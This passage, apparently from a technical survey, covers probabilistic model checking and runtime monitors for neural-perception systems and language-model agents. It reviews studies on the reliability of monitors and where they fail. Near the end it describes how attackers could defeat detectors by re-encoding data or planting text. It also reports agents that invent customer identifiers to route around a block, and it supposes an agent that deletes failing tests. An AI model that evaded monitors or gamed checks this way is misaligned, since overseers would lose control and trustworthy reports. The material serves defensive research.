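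Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Păsăreanu and colleagues built new error tables from only the images that passed and added the guard to the model. At N = 4, the guard cut both error probabilities by about half. They also found that the probability of handing over control was very small.

That result is probably too optimistic. In the model, each new picture passes with probability 0.821, regardless of whether the previous one passed. If the system hands control to the pilot after five failures in a row, the chance of a handover at any one step is 0.179⁵, or about 1 in 5,400. But two pictures taken a moment apart show almost the same scene. If glare makes one fail, the next will probably fail too, so the pilot will have to take over more often than in the model.

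A guard can also restrict the controller's actions instead of rejecting pictures. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tested this on the taxiing system in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their network returns a set of possible states for each picture, and conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a probability the user chooses. The controller may take an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. This reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a guard that used only the network's best guess.

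The technique relies on exchangeable data, which roughly means that swapping images used to set it up with images it is later applied to would make no statistical difference. A change in the weather could break this assumption. The guard could also break it, because it changes which positions the aircraft visits and which images the camera takes.

When the set contains states that call for opposite actions, the guard may allow no action. The system is then stuck and has to stop or hand over control. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a guard has perfect perception, never gets stuck and allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is 9.5%, so even a strict limit on each action can allow a considerable risk over a whole run.

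### Limits of an error table

The taxiing model draws each image independently from a fixed distribution, which is why Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result an average-case analysis. On a real taxiway, the network may misread the same stretch in the same way several times in a row, and repeated errors like these are what push an aircraft off course.

The probabilities are also estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts in the tables into confidence intervals for the final answers. PRISM answered an original query at N = 30 in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but FACT could not get beyond N = 4 within two hours. At N = 4, the charted intervals extend to about 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far, well above the single estimates of 0.9% and 1.7%.

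Even these intervals don't account for mistakes that never occurred in the data. The network never judged a left heading to be a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. By the rule for clean test runs, 2,101 images without this mistake support only an upper bound of about 1 in 700 on its probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a formal proof about the network could rule such mistakes out.

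The paper also uses separate tables for position and heading, which treats errors in one as independent of errors in the other. This makes the model simpler, but a dark or blurred picture could easily cause both errors at once. The paper suggests a joint table as the more precise alternative.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

Two years later, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split the Boeing images by lighting. The network judged heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones, so the original table's overall figure of 70% understates its accuracy in bright images and overstates it in dark ones.

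Watson and colleagues built a joint table of position and heading for each condition. In the dark, when the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network classified 499 images correctly and 621 as heading left. It was therefore more likely to steer the aircraft right than to keep it straight.

They then calculated the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each. The figures are for the worst starting point, provided the aircraft begins on the centre line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

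| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. An airport that used the system only in daylight would therefore face a much lower risk than one that used it at night.

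A designer may not know in advance how the lighting will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's position and heading that every stretch preserves. Suppose that whenever the condition holds at the start of a stretch, the probability of an error in that stretch is at most ε, and the condition holds again at the end if there was no error. Then the probability of an error in k stretches is at most

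```
1 - (1 - ε)^k
```

whatever order the bright and dark stretches come in. This treats the lighting as an adversary that picks the worst sequence. For the taxiing system, they proved the bound with ε = 0.306, which gives 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. In bright light alone, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which gives about 5% for five.

Joint tables remove the assumption that position and heading errors are independent, and splitting the tables by lighting lets the distribution of images change during a run. But while the lighting stays the same, the model still draws each image independently. It also has only two lighting conditions and none in between, such as dusk. Watson and colleagues advise taking the exact probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the model simplifies the real aircraft so much.

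### Assuming nothing about the network

The accuracy of an error table depends on the images used to build it. The assumption-generation study avoids this problem by assuming the network can give any answer at any time, however wrong. It then computes which sequences of answers keep the aircraft safe and uses the result as a monitor that stops the system before it acts on a dangerous answer.

The monitor for the three-band taxiway has seven states. From the starting position, it accepts any answer. If the controller then turns right, the monitor accepts only answers that make the controller turn left next, and otherwise stops the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with PRISM that the monitored aircraft never breaks either safety property.

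This works without any knowledge of the aircraft's true position because the aircraft's movements in the model are deterministic, so its position can be calculated from where it started and which commands it received. The monitor's seven states are the seven combinations of band and heading that the aircraft can reach. The guarantee therefore no longer depends on the network, but it depends completely on the model of the aircraft's movements. In practice, wind or worn tyres would gradually move the aircraft away from the position the monitor had calculated.

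The monitor can also stop the system very often. In the three-band model, it steps in exactly when the next command would cause an error, so it turns every error into a stop and leaves the total of errors and stops unchanged. With the original error tables, it would stop the aircraft within two steps about 8% of the time. With a more accurate network, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop grew much more slowly with the horizon but still tended towards 1.

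The worst-case analysis also shows which mistakes matter. When the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, the controller should turn left. It still does so if the network misclassifies the position as the middle band or the heading as straight, as long as the network does not make both mistakes at once. An accuracy score counts both mistakes against the network, although neither causes harm on its own. Boeing used these results to help set requirements for the network.

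### Safe-visor

In the taxiing system, the neural network handles only perception, and a conventional controller makes the decisions. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) deals with a learned controller that makes the decisions itself. The paper's design, Safe-visor, assumes nothing about this controller and adds two verifiable components, a safety advisor and a supervisor. The safety advisor is a simple controller designed only to keep the system safe. At every step, the supervisor chooses whether to pass on the learned controller's command or use the advisor's.

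The designer sets η, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the safety property within the horizon. Before each step, the supervisor estimates the risk of accepting the proposed command:

```
risk = 1 - C1 · C2

C1 = lowest probability of having stayed safe up to now
C2 = lowest probability of staying safe from now on, if the system
     carries out this command and the safety advisor takes over afterwards
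```

The supervisor accepts the command only if this risk is at most η. The learned controller in effect has a risk budget, and each risk it takes leaves less for later. For example, suppose η is 0.01, C1 is 0.995 and C2 is 0.994. The past and the future each carry a risk of less than 1%, but together they come to 1.1%, so the supervisor rejects the command.

The system is a stochastic game because an adversary, such as a vehicle that the system is trying to follow, may be working against it. The supervisor calculates future risk using a version of value iteration in which the advisor minimises the risk and the adversary maximises it. The adversary may see the advisor's choice before making its own. Zhong and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking the safety property is at most η, whatever the adversary does and whatever commands the learned controller proposes. The guarantee would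 therefore hold even if the controller were trying to cause a crash.

The test of Safe-visor used a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle along each of two axes for one minute, or 600 steps. η was 0.01. In 100,000 runs, random commands replaced those of the learned controller. The drone never stayed within its limits for the full minute without Safe-visor, but did so in every run with it, even though the supervisor accepted about 70% of the random commands. The vehicle also moved at random, because its worst-case strategy was hard to compute, so only the proof covers the worst case.

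Zhong and colleagues then flew a real drone with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The drone drifted out of range under the controller alone but stayed within range with Safe-visor. However, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the controller's commands on one axis and 8% on the other, so nearly all the commands came from the safety advisor. The controller had learned in a simulation that didn't match the real drone well.

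### What carries over to language models

Safe-visor needs a reliable model of the system's surroundings. For the drone, a short equation predicts the next position and speed from the current ones, with limits on acceleration and a noise term that Zhong and colleagues measured in trials. A motion-capture system gives the supervisor the drone's exact position. Nobody has an equation that predicts what a language model's command will do to a company's servers, or how a customer will respond to an email the model sends. An overseer may not even know the full current state of the servers.

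The design also needs a safe fallback. The drone's advisor can take over in mid-flight and keep following the vehicle. For a language-model agent, the usual fallback is to refuse an action or stop the agent. This is probably safe if the agent has proposed a code change that nobody has merged, but it may not be if the agent is halfway through moving a database. Safe-visor is therefore most promising for narrow tasks in which the overseer can predict and undo the effects of each action.

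Error tables transfer more easily because building them takes only test data. A trusted monitor's table has two rows. The row for harmless outputs gives the false-alarm rate, and the row for violations gives the detection rate.

The difference is that an adversary chooses which outputs the monitor sees, whereas nothing on a taxiway picks pictures to fool the network. The split by lighting suggests a partial remedy. The modeller can give each kind of violation its own row and let the adversary choose the row:

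```
[obvious] true -> 0.8:(flag'=1) + 0.2:(flag'=0);
[subtle]  true -> 0.3:(flag'=1) + 0.7:(flag'=0);
```

A search will then find the kind that does best against the whole protocol, including its audits and penalties. But each row is still an average, and an adversary that knows the monitor well could pick the hardest example within a kind.

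## Language-model agents inside a checked model

An error table gives a neural network's average behaviour in each true state. A language-model agent is hard to describe this way, because it can take many actions and each choice depends on a long, varied text. Researchers have instead queried an agent in every state of a small task, learned a model by watching an agent work, and calculated a bound on the risk of each action just before the agent takes it.

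### Asking the agent in every state

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from a Markov decision process that describes a task. Their program turns the first state into a prompt, sends it to a language model and reads an action from the reply. It then adds the states this action can lead to and repeats the process for each of them until it finds no new states. The result is a Markov chain, because the replies fix the action in every state, and the model checker Storm calculates the exact probability of failure.

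The method does not need access to the network's internals, and it skips states the agent never reaches. It contains no adversary, so it shows only what this particular agent would do.

Gross and colleagues used three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes in it. It moves in the direction it chose about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Taxi, it has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. In Stock Market, it trades shares and must not lose all its money. They tested five small open-weight models on a laptop processor and compared them with agents trained on each task by reinforcement learning:

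| Agent | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Waiting for the language model took up nearly all the running time. Llama took 678 seconds for the 691 states it reached in Stock Market, or about a second per state. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The reinforcement-learning agents took five seconds or less on every task. At one query per second, a task with a million states would take more than eleven days.

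Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading because the agent never reaches the goal. Its Markov chain has only four states, and on this map the only way to stay on four squares with no risk of falling in is to answer "up" every time, which makes the agent slide back and forth along the top row forever. The reinforcement-learning agent looks worse because it falls in with probability 0.18, but no agent can reach the goal with a probability above about 0.82, so its result is close to the best possible for an agent that does the task. Gross and colleagues checked only the probability of falling in. Checking the probability of reaching the goal would have shown the difference.

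*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the same construction to check policies that language models write, and compares the probability each policy achieves with the best that any policy could achieve. A designer can then tell whether a bad result comes from the agent or from the task.

### What the result depends on

Each figure comes from a single combination of model version, prompt format, reply-reading program and random seed. In Taxi, DeepSeek gave no valid action in two of the six states it reached. The program substituted a default action in those states, which may partly explain DeepSeek's score of zero.

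Rewording the prompt could change the model's answer in any state, and a single changed answer can lead to states that the check never covered. A new model version could do the same, even if it performs better on average. Zabolotnii (2026) proposes in *Trust Is Not a Score* that a reviewer's approval of an agent's action should lapse when any component changes version. The same rule would suit these results. Repeating the check is quick for small tasks, since most of the Taxi checks took less than half a minute.

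A language model normally picks each piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The agent might act differently under another seed. The checker could include this randomness if it had the probabilities, but Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide them.

The agents also had no memory. Each prompt described only the current state, so one query per state was enough, or at most 17 for the whole Frozen Lake task. Deployed agents usually see a record of their past actions, so the same state can appear in many different prompts. Each move in Frozen Lake has up to three outcomes, so ten moves can produce up to 59,049 histories, and an agent with memory might act differently after each one. Emails and web pages would make the number of possible prompts far larger.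 The check therefore can't cover an agent that behaves well until it has read a certain email, unless the modeller has included that email in the state.

### Learning a model by watching the agent

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that builds a model of an agent while the agent runs. A developer first lists the states and actions to track in a configuration file. Whenever the agent uses a tool, AgentGuard records the state, the action and the next state, and updates the estimated transition probabilities in a Markov decision process. It periodically passes this model to Storm through Storm's Python interface, which, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, makes Storm easy to build into other software. If a probability computed by Storm crosses a set limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

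Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. AgentGuard might find that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Storm can then estimate the chance of a successful fix and the number of steps it will take. An overseer can stop a run that seems to be repeating the same steps without progress.

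These estimates may be too optimistic. Koohestani's queries compute the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps, which assumes that the agent makes the best available choice in every state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching the code leads to a fix 40% of the time and looking for similar calls 80% of the time. An agent that chooses them in the proportions above succeeds half the time, but the query returns 0.8. To predict what the agent will do, the model should treat its choices as random, with the observed frequencies. For harm, the highest probability is a cautious estimate, because it is based on the worst choices that AgentGuard has observed.

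The developer's list of states also limits what the model can show. If the state "tests passed" covers both a real repair and a run in which the agent deleted the failing tests, AgentGuard will average the two cases. Koohestani proposes future work on defining states automatically and on using stochastic games for systems of several agents.

Koohestani also points out that this kind of monitoring cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not taken. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, deal with part of this problem. They learn a Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment, and give a small probability to every transition that is possible but absent from the records:

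```
probability = (times seen + α) / (visits to the state + α · possible next states)
```

In their household robot example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded steps from one state, or about 17%. If that state has four possible successors and one never occurred, the unseen successor gets a probability of 0.5% with α = 1 and 0.05% with α = 0.1. The constant α keeps the model from treating an unseen event as impossible, but it also largely determines the risk the model assigns to that event.

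Wang and colleagues' monitor estimates the chance that a run will stay safe and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In simulated driving, with a threshold that produced no false alarms, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance. Koohestani built AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no comparable measurements.

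### When the agent's behaviour changes

AgentGuard's learned model describes past behaviour, so its observed frequencies can be slow to reflect a change. Suppose an agent has visited a state 10,000 times and taken a dangerous action on 100 of those visits, or 1%. An update to the language model then raises the rate to 20%. After 100 more visits, the learned rate has risen only to 1.2%. It reaches 10% after 9,000 visits from the update, by which time the agent has taken about 1,800 more dangerous actions.

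If the overseer counted only the last 200 visits, the learned rate would rise above 10% after about 100 visits, but the overseer would lose the older evidence. By the clean-runs calculation, 200 visits without a dangerous action support an upper bound no lower than 1.5%. Koohestani mentions learning methods designed for changing environments, which try to balance adapting quickly with keeping older evidence, but does not test one.

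ProbGuard learns its Markov chain in advance, so its probabilities stay the same until someone collects new runs. Wang and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are needed to keep the sampling error small, but the formula covers only error from having too few examples of the same behaviour.

A developer who knows when the language model changed can discard the old counts and start again. But if the agent's behavior changes because of a new kind of task, instructions hidden in a web page, or an opportunity it was waiting for, the overseer wouldn't know when to restart the counts.

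### Bounding the risk of each tool call

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, a study from Google DeepMind and other institutions, don't try to predict the agent's choices. Their monitor responds to each tool call the agent proposes:

1. Intercept: the monitor pauses the call before it runs.
2. Evaluate: it works out the state that the call would produce and the risk that this state breaks the security policy.
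3. Commit or block: if the risk is within the limit, the call runs and the new state becomes the current one. Otherwise the monitor discards the new state and sends the agent feedback, so that it can try something else.

Older monitors of this kind need a yes-or-no answer to every question, such as whether a file contains confidential data, but the answer often comes from a classifier that returns a probability. Using a threshold to turn each probability into a yes or no loses information that matters when several risks combine.

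In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' example, a policy forbids the agent to send an outside service anything based on messages about a certain company. A user has sent unreleased revenue figures under a project code name and then asked for a press release. The classifier gives the two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being sensitive. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, both pass and the call goes ahead. But the call breaks the policy if at least one message is sensitive, and the probability of that depends on how the two are related:

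| Relationship between the messages | Probability that at least one is sensitive |
|---|---|
| The second is sensitive only if the first is | 0.45 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875 |
| Never both sensitive | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

If the monitor has no information about the relationship, it has to use 0.70 as the combined risk. With a limit of 0.5, it blocks the call.

### The exact linear program

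To find the worst case in general, Solko-Breslin and colleagues give a variable to every combination of true and false facts. In the example, q11 is the probability that both messages are sensitive, q10 that only the first is, q01 that only the second is, and q00 that neither is. The worst case is the solution of a linear program:

```
maximise     q11 + q10 + q01

subject to   q11 + q10 = 0.45             first message sensitive
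             q11 + q01 = 0.25             second message sensitive
             q11 + q10 + q01 + q00 = 1
             no variable below 0
```

The quantity to maximise equals 0.70 − q11, so it is largest when q11 is 0. A designer who knows more can add constraints to the program. For instance, if the two messages tend to be sensitive together, q11 is at least 0.45 × 0.25, and the worst case falls from 0.70 to 0.5875.

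The same method applies when data passes through several commands. In a second example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction fails. If these three events are independent, the risk is 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, and the risk is 0.30. A monitor that blocks at a risk of 0.30 or more would therefore stop the file only if it used the worst-case calculation.

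### Bounding a detector's failure rate

The failure probability of 0.1 has to come from somewhere. Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose testing the tool on N examples with known answers, counting the k failures, and using the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer would be only α, typically 5%:

```
u = F⁻¹(1 - α; k + 1, N - k)
```

F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in statistical software. With no failures, the formula reduces to the clean-runs calculation. The next table shows tools that each failed in 1% of tests:

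| Failures | Tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.2% |

The final risk bound depends on all of these detector bounds holding at once. With 20 bounds from separate tests, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. Raising the confidence for each to 99.75% lowers this chance to at most 5%, but loosens each bound.

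### Detectors that fail together

Correlated errors matter most when a designer relies on several detectors as backups for one another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. Together they miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but if they miss the same violations, they still miss 10% and the second monitor adds nothing. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of running one redaction tool twice on the same file, where the second run will miss whatever the first one missed.

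The linear program assumes the worst case, so adding a second monitor doesn't improve its result unless the designer supplies evidence about how often the two fail together. Testing both monitors on the same violations provides this evidence. If each misses 100 of 1,000 violations, and 40 of those are missed by both, the joint miss rate is 4%, with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2%. Both figures are below the 10% miss rate of either monitor alone, but well above the 1% the designer would get by assuming independence and multiplying the two rates.

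Assuming the worst about how failures combine makes a monitor more restrictive over long tasks. Suppose an agent merges 50 sensitive files after redacting each one, and each redaction fails with a probability of at most 1%. The worst-case risk that something sensitive remains is 50%, compared with 39% if the failures are independent. With 100 files, the worst-case bound reaches 100%, and a monitor with any lower limit would block the result. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach.

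A per-call limit can also let risk build up. If an agent sends ten files, each with a 20% chance of being sensitive, every one passes a limit of 30%. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is 89% if the risks are independent, and could be 100% if they are not. The designer can avoid this by having the monitor apply the limit to the probability that at least one file sent so far is sensitive, so that it covers the whole task.

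### A faster bound

The exact program doubles in size with every fact, and with 40 facts it has about a trillion variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer can be higher than the exact one but never lower. It keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair is true together. For 40 facts, that is a matrix with 861 different entries.

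Every valid set of probabilities produces a positive semidefinite matrix, and standard software can maximise the risk over all such matrices. Some of these matrices match no valid set of probabilities, so the resulting maximum can be too high. To make pairs of facts sufficient, Solko-Breslin and colleagues first prove that any policy in their rule language can be split into steps that each combine at most two facts.

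They tested the relaxation on 197 sequences of shell commands from a benchmark called Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 agent runs from another called ATBench. They compared it with Praline, an earlier tool that also makes no assumption of independence, with a simulation that treats all facts as independent, and with separate thresholds for each fact. With the limit on overall risk at 0.5, the results were:

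| Method | Intercode: risky actions blocked | Intercode: blocks that were correct | ATBench: risky actions blocked | ATBench: blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation with independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Separate thresholds | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The relaxation took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, while Praline took 1.0 and 7.2. On a third set of tasks, about information leaks in cryptographic software, the relaxation was slower, taking 1.9 seconds to Praline's 0.3.

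In this table, a risky action is one whose risk under the exact linear program exceeds the limit. The relaxation can't give a lower risk than the exact program, so its 100% in the first column follows from the proof. The simulation was likely to do worse, because the test scored it against a worst case that it isn't designed to calculate. The more informative results are the relaxation's speed and how few actions it blocked unnecessarily, which shows that it stays close to the exact answer.

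Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detectors' probabilities at random for these two benchmarks, so the table contains no evidence about real leaks. They also left out any task with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program was too slow to score it. The bound is most likely to become too loose to use on those larger tasks.

### Can an attacker make the detector fail?

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume a strong attacker in most respects. The attacker can influence the instructions and data the agent receives, and it knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates. It cannot switch off the monitor or change the policy. But they assume that the attacker has no effect on how often the detectors fail, and leave it to others to check that assumption.

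The assumption is hard to reconcile with the attacker's other powers, because the detectors often read data that the attacker can influence. In the file example, suppose the attacker can get the agent to rewrite the confidential parts of file A in a code that the redaction tool doesn't recognise. The tool then fails every time, so its failure probability is 1 instead of 0.1. With that value, the linear program returns a worst-case risk of 1, but the monitor would still report 0.30. A Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't help, because it applies to the average failure rate estimated from test examples, and the attacker chooses the input.

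Solko-Breslin and colleagues offer two justifications. One is that the detector may read only trusted data. This is reasonable for a company's own files if neither the agent nor an outsider could have changed them, but not for incoming emails, web pages or anything the agent wrote. The other is that developers may have trained the detector to withstand certain changes to its input. An attacker would look for changes the training didn't cover. Zabolotnii cites a test in which planted text lowered a language-model monitor's suspicion scores for harmful actions, sometimes enough to let the actions through.

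A cautious designer could set the failure probability to 1 for any detector whose input an attacker can control. The bound would be valid, but the monitor would block many harmless calls. Measuring the failure rate under the strongest attacks that testers can find gives a more useful figure, but it may be too low if an attacker finds a stronger attack.

An attacker can also avoid the detectors altogether. Zabolotnii tested a rule that lets a coding agent act only if every condition in a set holds. On cases written by another company's model, it let through 35 of 79 planted failures because no detector covered them. A weighted score based on the same detectors let through the same number. The linear program has this weakness too, since it can't include a risk that nobody has written down as a fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their rules have to describe how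 each command passes data on, but real agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance.

### How this work compares with other checks on agents

Methods that calculate probabilities are still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. Only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. The review's original search missed AgentGuard, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues published after it closed.

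Most of the alternatives check fixed rules. AgentProof, for example, examines an agent's workflow before it runs, and handles workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. Of 18 workflows it checked, 55% broke a rule about human approval. But it needs the whole workflow in advance, and most agents choose their next step as they go. Agent-C restricts the language model's output as it is generated, so that tool calls follow a required order. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%. Both give firmer answers than a risk estimate when the rule concerns something directly observable, such as whether a login came before a payment, but they can use a classifier's probability of 0.45 only after it is converted to a yes or no.

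Dantas and colleagues found that systems that check whole plans have handled only about 5 to 30 actions, while runtime monitors give guarantees for one step or a short horizon. They rated the evidence very weak for seven of the field's nine main claims, including the claim about ProbGuard's early warnings. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most monitoring studies specify only local safeguards, without connecting them to the system's overall requirements.

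Mistakes in writing the safety property are another risk. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time, although nearly all of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax. A checker would not detect that a property with valid syntax has the wrong meaning, so a person still has to read the property before relying on the result.

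Dantas and colleagues also describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often looked for another unsafe route, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past a check. This is one study of two open-weight models, but agents could respond the same way to any monitor that blocks a call and lets them continue.

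A model of such a protocol should therefore let the agent try again. If a detector misses each new version of a forbidden call with probability 0.1, independently of the others, an agent with ten attempts gets at least one through with probability 0.65. Ending the run after the second block limits the agent to two attempts, which lowers the probability to 0.19. Ending it after the first block lowers the probability to 0.1, but then every false alarm ends a harmless run.

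## Verified software that failed in use

Ordinary software is easier to model than a language-model agent because engineers can read its code and prove statements about it. Some verified software has failed anyway, and these cases help identify where a guarantee about a model can fail to hold for the running system.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Such systems need a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or servers crash, and programmers often make mistakes implementing one. Each came with a proof that its implementation was correct, and a program had checked every step.

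Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code. They found 16 bugs:

| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (the statement of what the system must do) | 2 | The code still passed verification without its protection against running a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
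| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk |
| Verified protocol logic | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code could make a server crash or hang. Others caused servers to return wrong data. The proof of Chapar's algorithms, for example, was valid but assumed a reliable network. Chapar's servers exchanged updates in a way that allowed the network to lose or duplicate them, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

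One of the 11 bugs involved a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory and crashed Verdi when a server that was more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The specification bugs did not affect the running systems, but they could have hidden later mistakes. In IronFleet, changing seven lines of code removed the protection against running a request twice, and the program still passed verification. If the request were a payment, a customer could pay twice. IronFleet's developers did not count this as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include that protection. A user who assumed it did would have misunderstood what the proof guaranteed.

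Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that verification removed a class of errors. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The counts are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems had more features and far more users. But verified code should have fewer errors, because a mistake there can survive only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it.

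Fonseca and colleagues also found that the remaining errors were concentrated in the proof's assumptions, but this partly reflects the study's design. If the verified logic has no bugs, any bugs must be elsewhere, and the study did not examine the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. The more useful finding is that the faulty parts typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, so developers can focus their testing there. The team built a toolkit for this testing that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it might catch a smaller share of new ones.

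In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes a 2026 test with a similar result. An AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on a compression program verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime software that Lean programs depend on, and a bug in a file parser that nobody had verified.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

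When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the network to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) nevertheless describes an attack on the handshake that affected nearly every Wi-Fi device. Vanhoef notes that for more than a decade before that, nobody had found an attack on the handshake other than guessing the password.

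The encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Installing a key resets the counter. If a handshake message arrived twice, many devices installed the same key twice and began repeating counter values. An attacker could cause this and then decrypt some of the traffic.

The proofs remained valid because the attacker never learned the key. But the model of the handshake left out the step in which the device installs the key, so even an exhaustive search of that model would have missed the attack. The first model of the military alert queue similarly left out the moves that broke its policy. The encryption proof assumed that counter values never repeat, which the handshake proof did not guarantee. Researchers later added key installation to a formal model, reproduced the attack, and proved that certain fixes prevent it.

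### Testing running code against its model

Developers can look for differences between a program and its model by recording what the program does and checking whether the model allows it. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) used this method on CCF, the software behind Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that stores tamper-proof records. CCF keeps the same log of transactions on several servers, one of which leads the others. Its protocol began as Raft, a well-known protocol, but Microsoft had changed it so much that existing proofs no longer applied.

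The team wrote a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and possible steps. They then compared the program with it:

1. Run a test and record events, such as a server sending a message or becoming leader.
2. Have a model checker look for a run of the model that matches the record.
3. If no run matches, find out whether the mistake is in the program, the model or the recording.

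The records are incomplete. For example, they do not show which messages the network lost, so the model checker has to consider possible losses at every step. In one case, listing every run that could explain a record took about an hour, while finding only the first took less than a second.

Howard and colleagues describe six serious bugs, all of which the team fixed before they affected users. The first five could have made the servers' logs inconsistent, and the sixth could have stopped the system permanently:

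| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Servers counted election votes incorrectly while the group of servers was changing | Exhaustive search of the model, which took 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could confirm entries from an earlier leader too soon | Comparing the code with the model by hand |
| A leader could confirm entries after receiving a rejection | Matching records to the model, then simulating the corrected model |
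| A server could delete entries it needed to keep | Investigating test records that did not match |
| A server could report that it held entries that might conflict with the leader's | Investigating the deletion bug |
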